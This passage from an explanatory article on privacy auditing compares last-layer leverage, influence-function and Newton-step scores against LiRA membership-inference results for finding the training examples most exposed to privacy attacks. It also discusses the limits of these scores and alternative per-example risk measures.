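With 128 images, a correlation of 0.50 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.36 to 0.62, so the first two results are effectively the same. The last layer gave as good a ranking as the whole network with far less computation.

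The third result is a warning because a privacy score should predict the gap, which measures what training on the image changed. The leverage score could follow LiRA's output without following the gap if leverage and LiRA both respond to something that doesn't depend on membership, such as how confidently the model classifies the image. Another possible explanation is that the residuals average zero in both of the theorem's cases, so leverage describes a difference in their spread but not in their means.

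Dorseuil and colleagues also compared LiRA's error curves for the 2% of images with the highest leverage scores and the 2% with the lowest. This is an easy test to pass, because a score can separate these two groups clearly and still misplace many individual images. For example, if exposure and score follow a joint normal distribution with a rank correlation of 0.5, average exposure would be 1.25 standard deviations above the mean in the top 2% and 1.25 below it in the bottom 2%.

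Both versions of the paper show images with extreme scores. These help an auditor see whether a score picks out odd or mislabelled images, but an odd image isn't necessarily an exposed one. The revised paper also lists high-scoring film-review phrases, including "spider-man" and "played-out", from a model for which the scores identified fewer of the exposed examples than plain loss did.

### What a correlation of 0.5 is good for

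A correlation of this size is enough for a first screen. Under the same joint normal assumption, checking the top 5% of the ranking would find about 38% of the most exposed 1%, compared with 5% for a random selection. Checking the top 20% would find about 73%. An auditor could run LiRA's compute-intensive per-person analysis on that fifth of the data and find many more of the most exposed people than in a random sample of the same size.

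The auditor would never check the other 27%, which is about 135 of the 500 most exposed people in a dataset of 50,000. A low score therefore doesn't guarantee anyone's privacy, and deleting the high-scoring records doesn't make a model private. A guarantee has to cover every record and every attack, which requires a method such as differential privacy.

The scores also need protection. Wang warns that a person's calculated privacy loss contains information about the whole dataset, so the data holder shouldn't publish it or even show it to the people who contributed data. The same caution applies to leverage scores because they also depend on everyone's data.

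### The revised scores

The November version replaces the Generalized Leverage Score with two scores that include the label error. One uses influence functions and the other a Newton step to estimate how much the loss on a training point would rise if the model were trained without it. Both are computed from the last layer alone.

Dorseuil and colleagues trained 200 shadow models and 16 target models in each setting. They ranked training points by LiRA's success rate on each point, then measured how many of the 1% most exposed appeared in the top 5% by each score. The table leaves out one small dataset whose results varied too much between models to be useful.

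| Data and model | Loss | Influence function | Newton step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood cell images, linear layer on DINOv2 features | 74.3% | 87.1% | 90.4% |
| California house prices, neural network | 52.2% | 75.5% | 74.9% |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional network | 53.7% | 62.2% | 62.8% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-20 | 23.5% | 35.2% | 36.8% |
| Film reviews, fine-tuned BERT | 28.2% | 28.8% | 28.8% |
| California house prices, ridge regression | 12.3% | 13.2% | 13.3% |
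| Film reviews, linear layer on BERT features | 10.7% | 8.9% | 8.2% |
| ImageNet-100, ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 18.6% | 18.3% |

The improvement over loss is large in four settings. On CIFAR-10, where each target model trained on 25,000 images, the Newton score's list of 1,250 images contained about 157 of the 250 most exposed. Computing the scores took 30 seconds per target model, compared with 13 hours to train the shadow models.

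The scores barely helped in ridge regression, the setting closest to the theory, probably because very few points were exposed. With a handful of coefficients and more than 8,000 training points, the average leverage is about 0.001. LiRA's success rate for a point is close to 50% and, if it is estimated from 200 models, has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, so most of the ranking the scores had to reproduce was noise. The signal was clearer at the very top of the ranking, where the influence score's top 0.1% contained 38% of the 0.1% most exposed points, compared with 6% for loss.

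The ImageNet-100 result is more worrying because those models were the most vulnerable, with an average LiRA success rate of 83%. Some had reached 99% training accuracy, where the residuals carry little information, as in the search for mislabelled examples. The scores also ranked the images in almost the same order as loss did (a correlation of 0.91). Dorseuil and colleagues had to use K-FAC for the large last layer, which may have added error.

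Scoring points before training on them avoids the vanishing residual. In a separate test on points outside each target model's training set, the Newton score identified 78.8% of the most exposed 1% on CIFAR-10 and 47.8% on CIFAR-100, compared with 74.6% and 43.2% for loss. A data holder could score new records with an existing model before adding them to the training data.

The CIFAR-10 results also show why rank correlation is a poor way to judge these scores. Loss and the Newton score had almost identical correlations with LiRA's success rate, 0.813 and 0.814, but the Newton score found many more of the most exposed images. A full-network influence score had the highest correlation, 0.821, but did worse than the last-layer scores at the top of the ranking. This isn't a fair test of the full network, because the solver converged only with a damping of 10, heavy enough to alter the scores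 considerably.

LiRA is also an imperfect standard. Jälkö and colleagues point out that shadow models trained on random halves of one dataset share training points, so their outputs vary less than those of models trained on independent data. If sampling were the only source of variation, this would halve the variance and make an AUC of 0.75 look like 0.83. Dorseuil and colleagues use such halves. The bias matters most for estimates of absolute risk, but it could also change the ranking of points if sampling accounts for more of the variation at some points than at others. Dorseuil and colleagues' scores were also worse at finding the points most vulnerable to two other attacks, particularly in regression.

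Exposure also depends on the network's design. Doan, Gu and Alouani (2026), in *Batch Normalization Amplifies Memorization and Privacy Risks*, compared image classifiers with and without batch normalisation, a common layer that rescales internal values. With 1% atypical images mixed into CIFAR-10, LiRA's AUC was at least 3% higher for networks with the layer, and with 5% at least 4% higher. An auditor should therefore recompute the scores whenever the architecture changes.

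### Other measures that need no retraining

Some recent alternatives rate the whole model instead of single examples. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) finds that the ratio of test loss to training loss closely tracks LiRA's success. *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* (2025) also aims to avoid training extra models. A developer can use such measures to detect that a model has become riskier during training, but like average attack accuracy, they can't identify whose data is exposed.

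Pollock, Shilov and colleagues (2024) rate the privacy risk of single examples in *Free Record-Level Privacy Risk Evaluation Through Artifact-Based Methods*. They save each example's loss throughout training and take the interquartile range of those losses, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles. Suppose an easy example has losses of 0.2, 0.02, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 at five checkpoints, while a hard one has 4, 3, 1, 0.1 and 0.01. Their final losses are equal, but their interquartile ranges are 0.01 and 2.9.

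Pollock and colleagues report that this measure finds vulnerable examples better than loss, and better than attacks that use only a few shadow models. It should degrade less than the last-layer scores when a network ends up fitting every label, because it includes the earlier losses. It can't be used on a finished model unless someone saved those losses during training. Dorseuil and colleagues didn't include it in their comparison, so it isn't clear which of the two approaches finds more of the people at risk.
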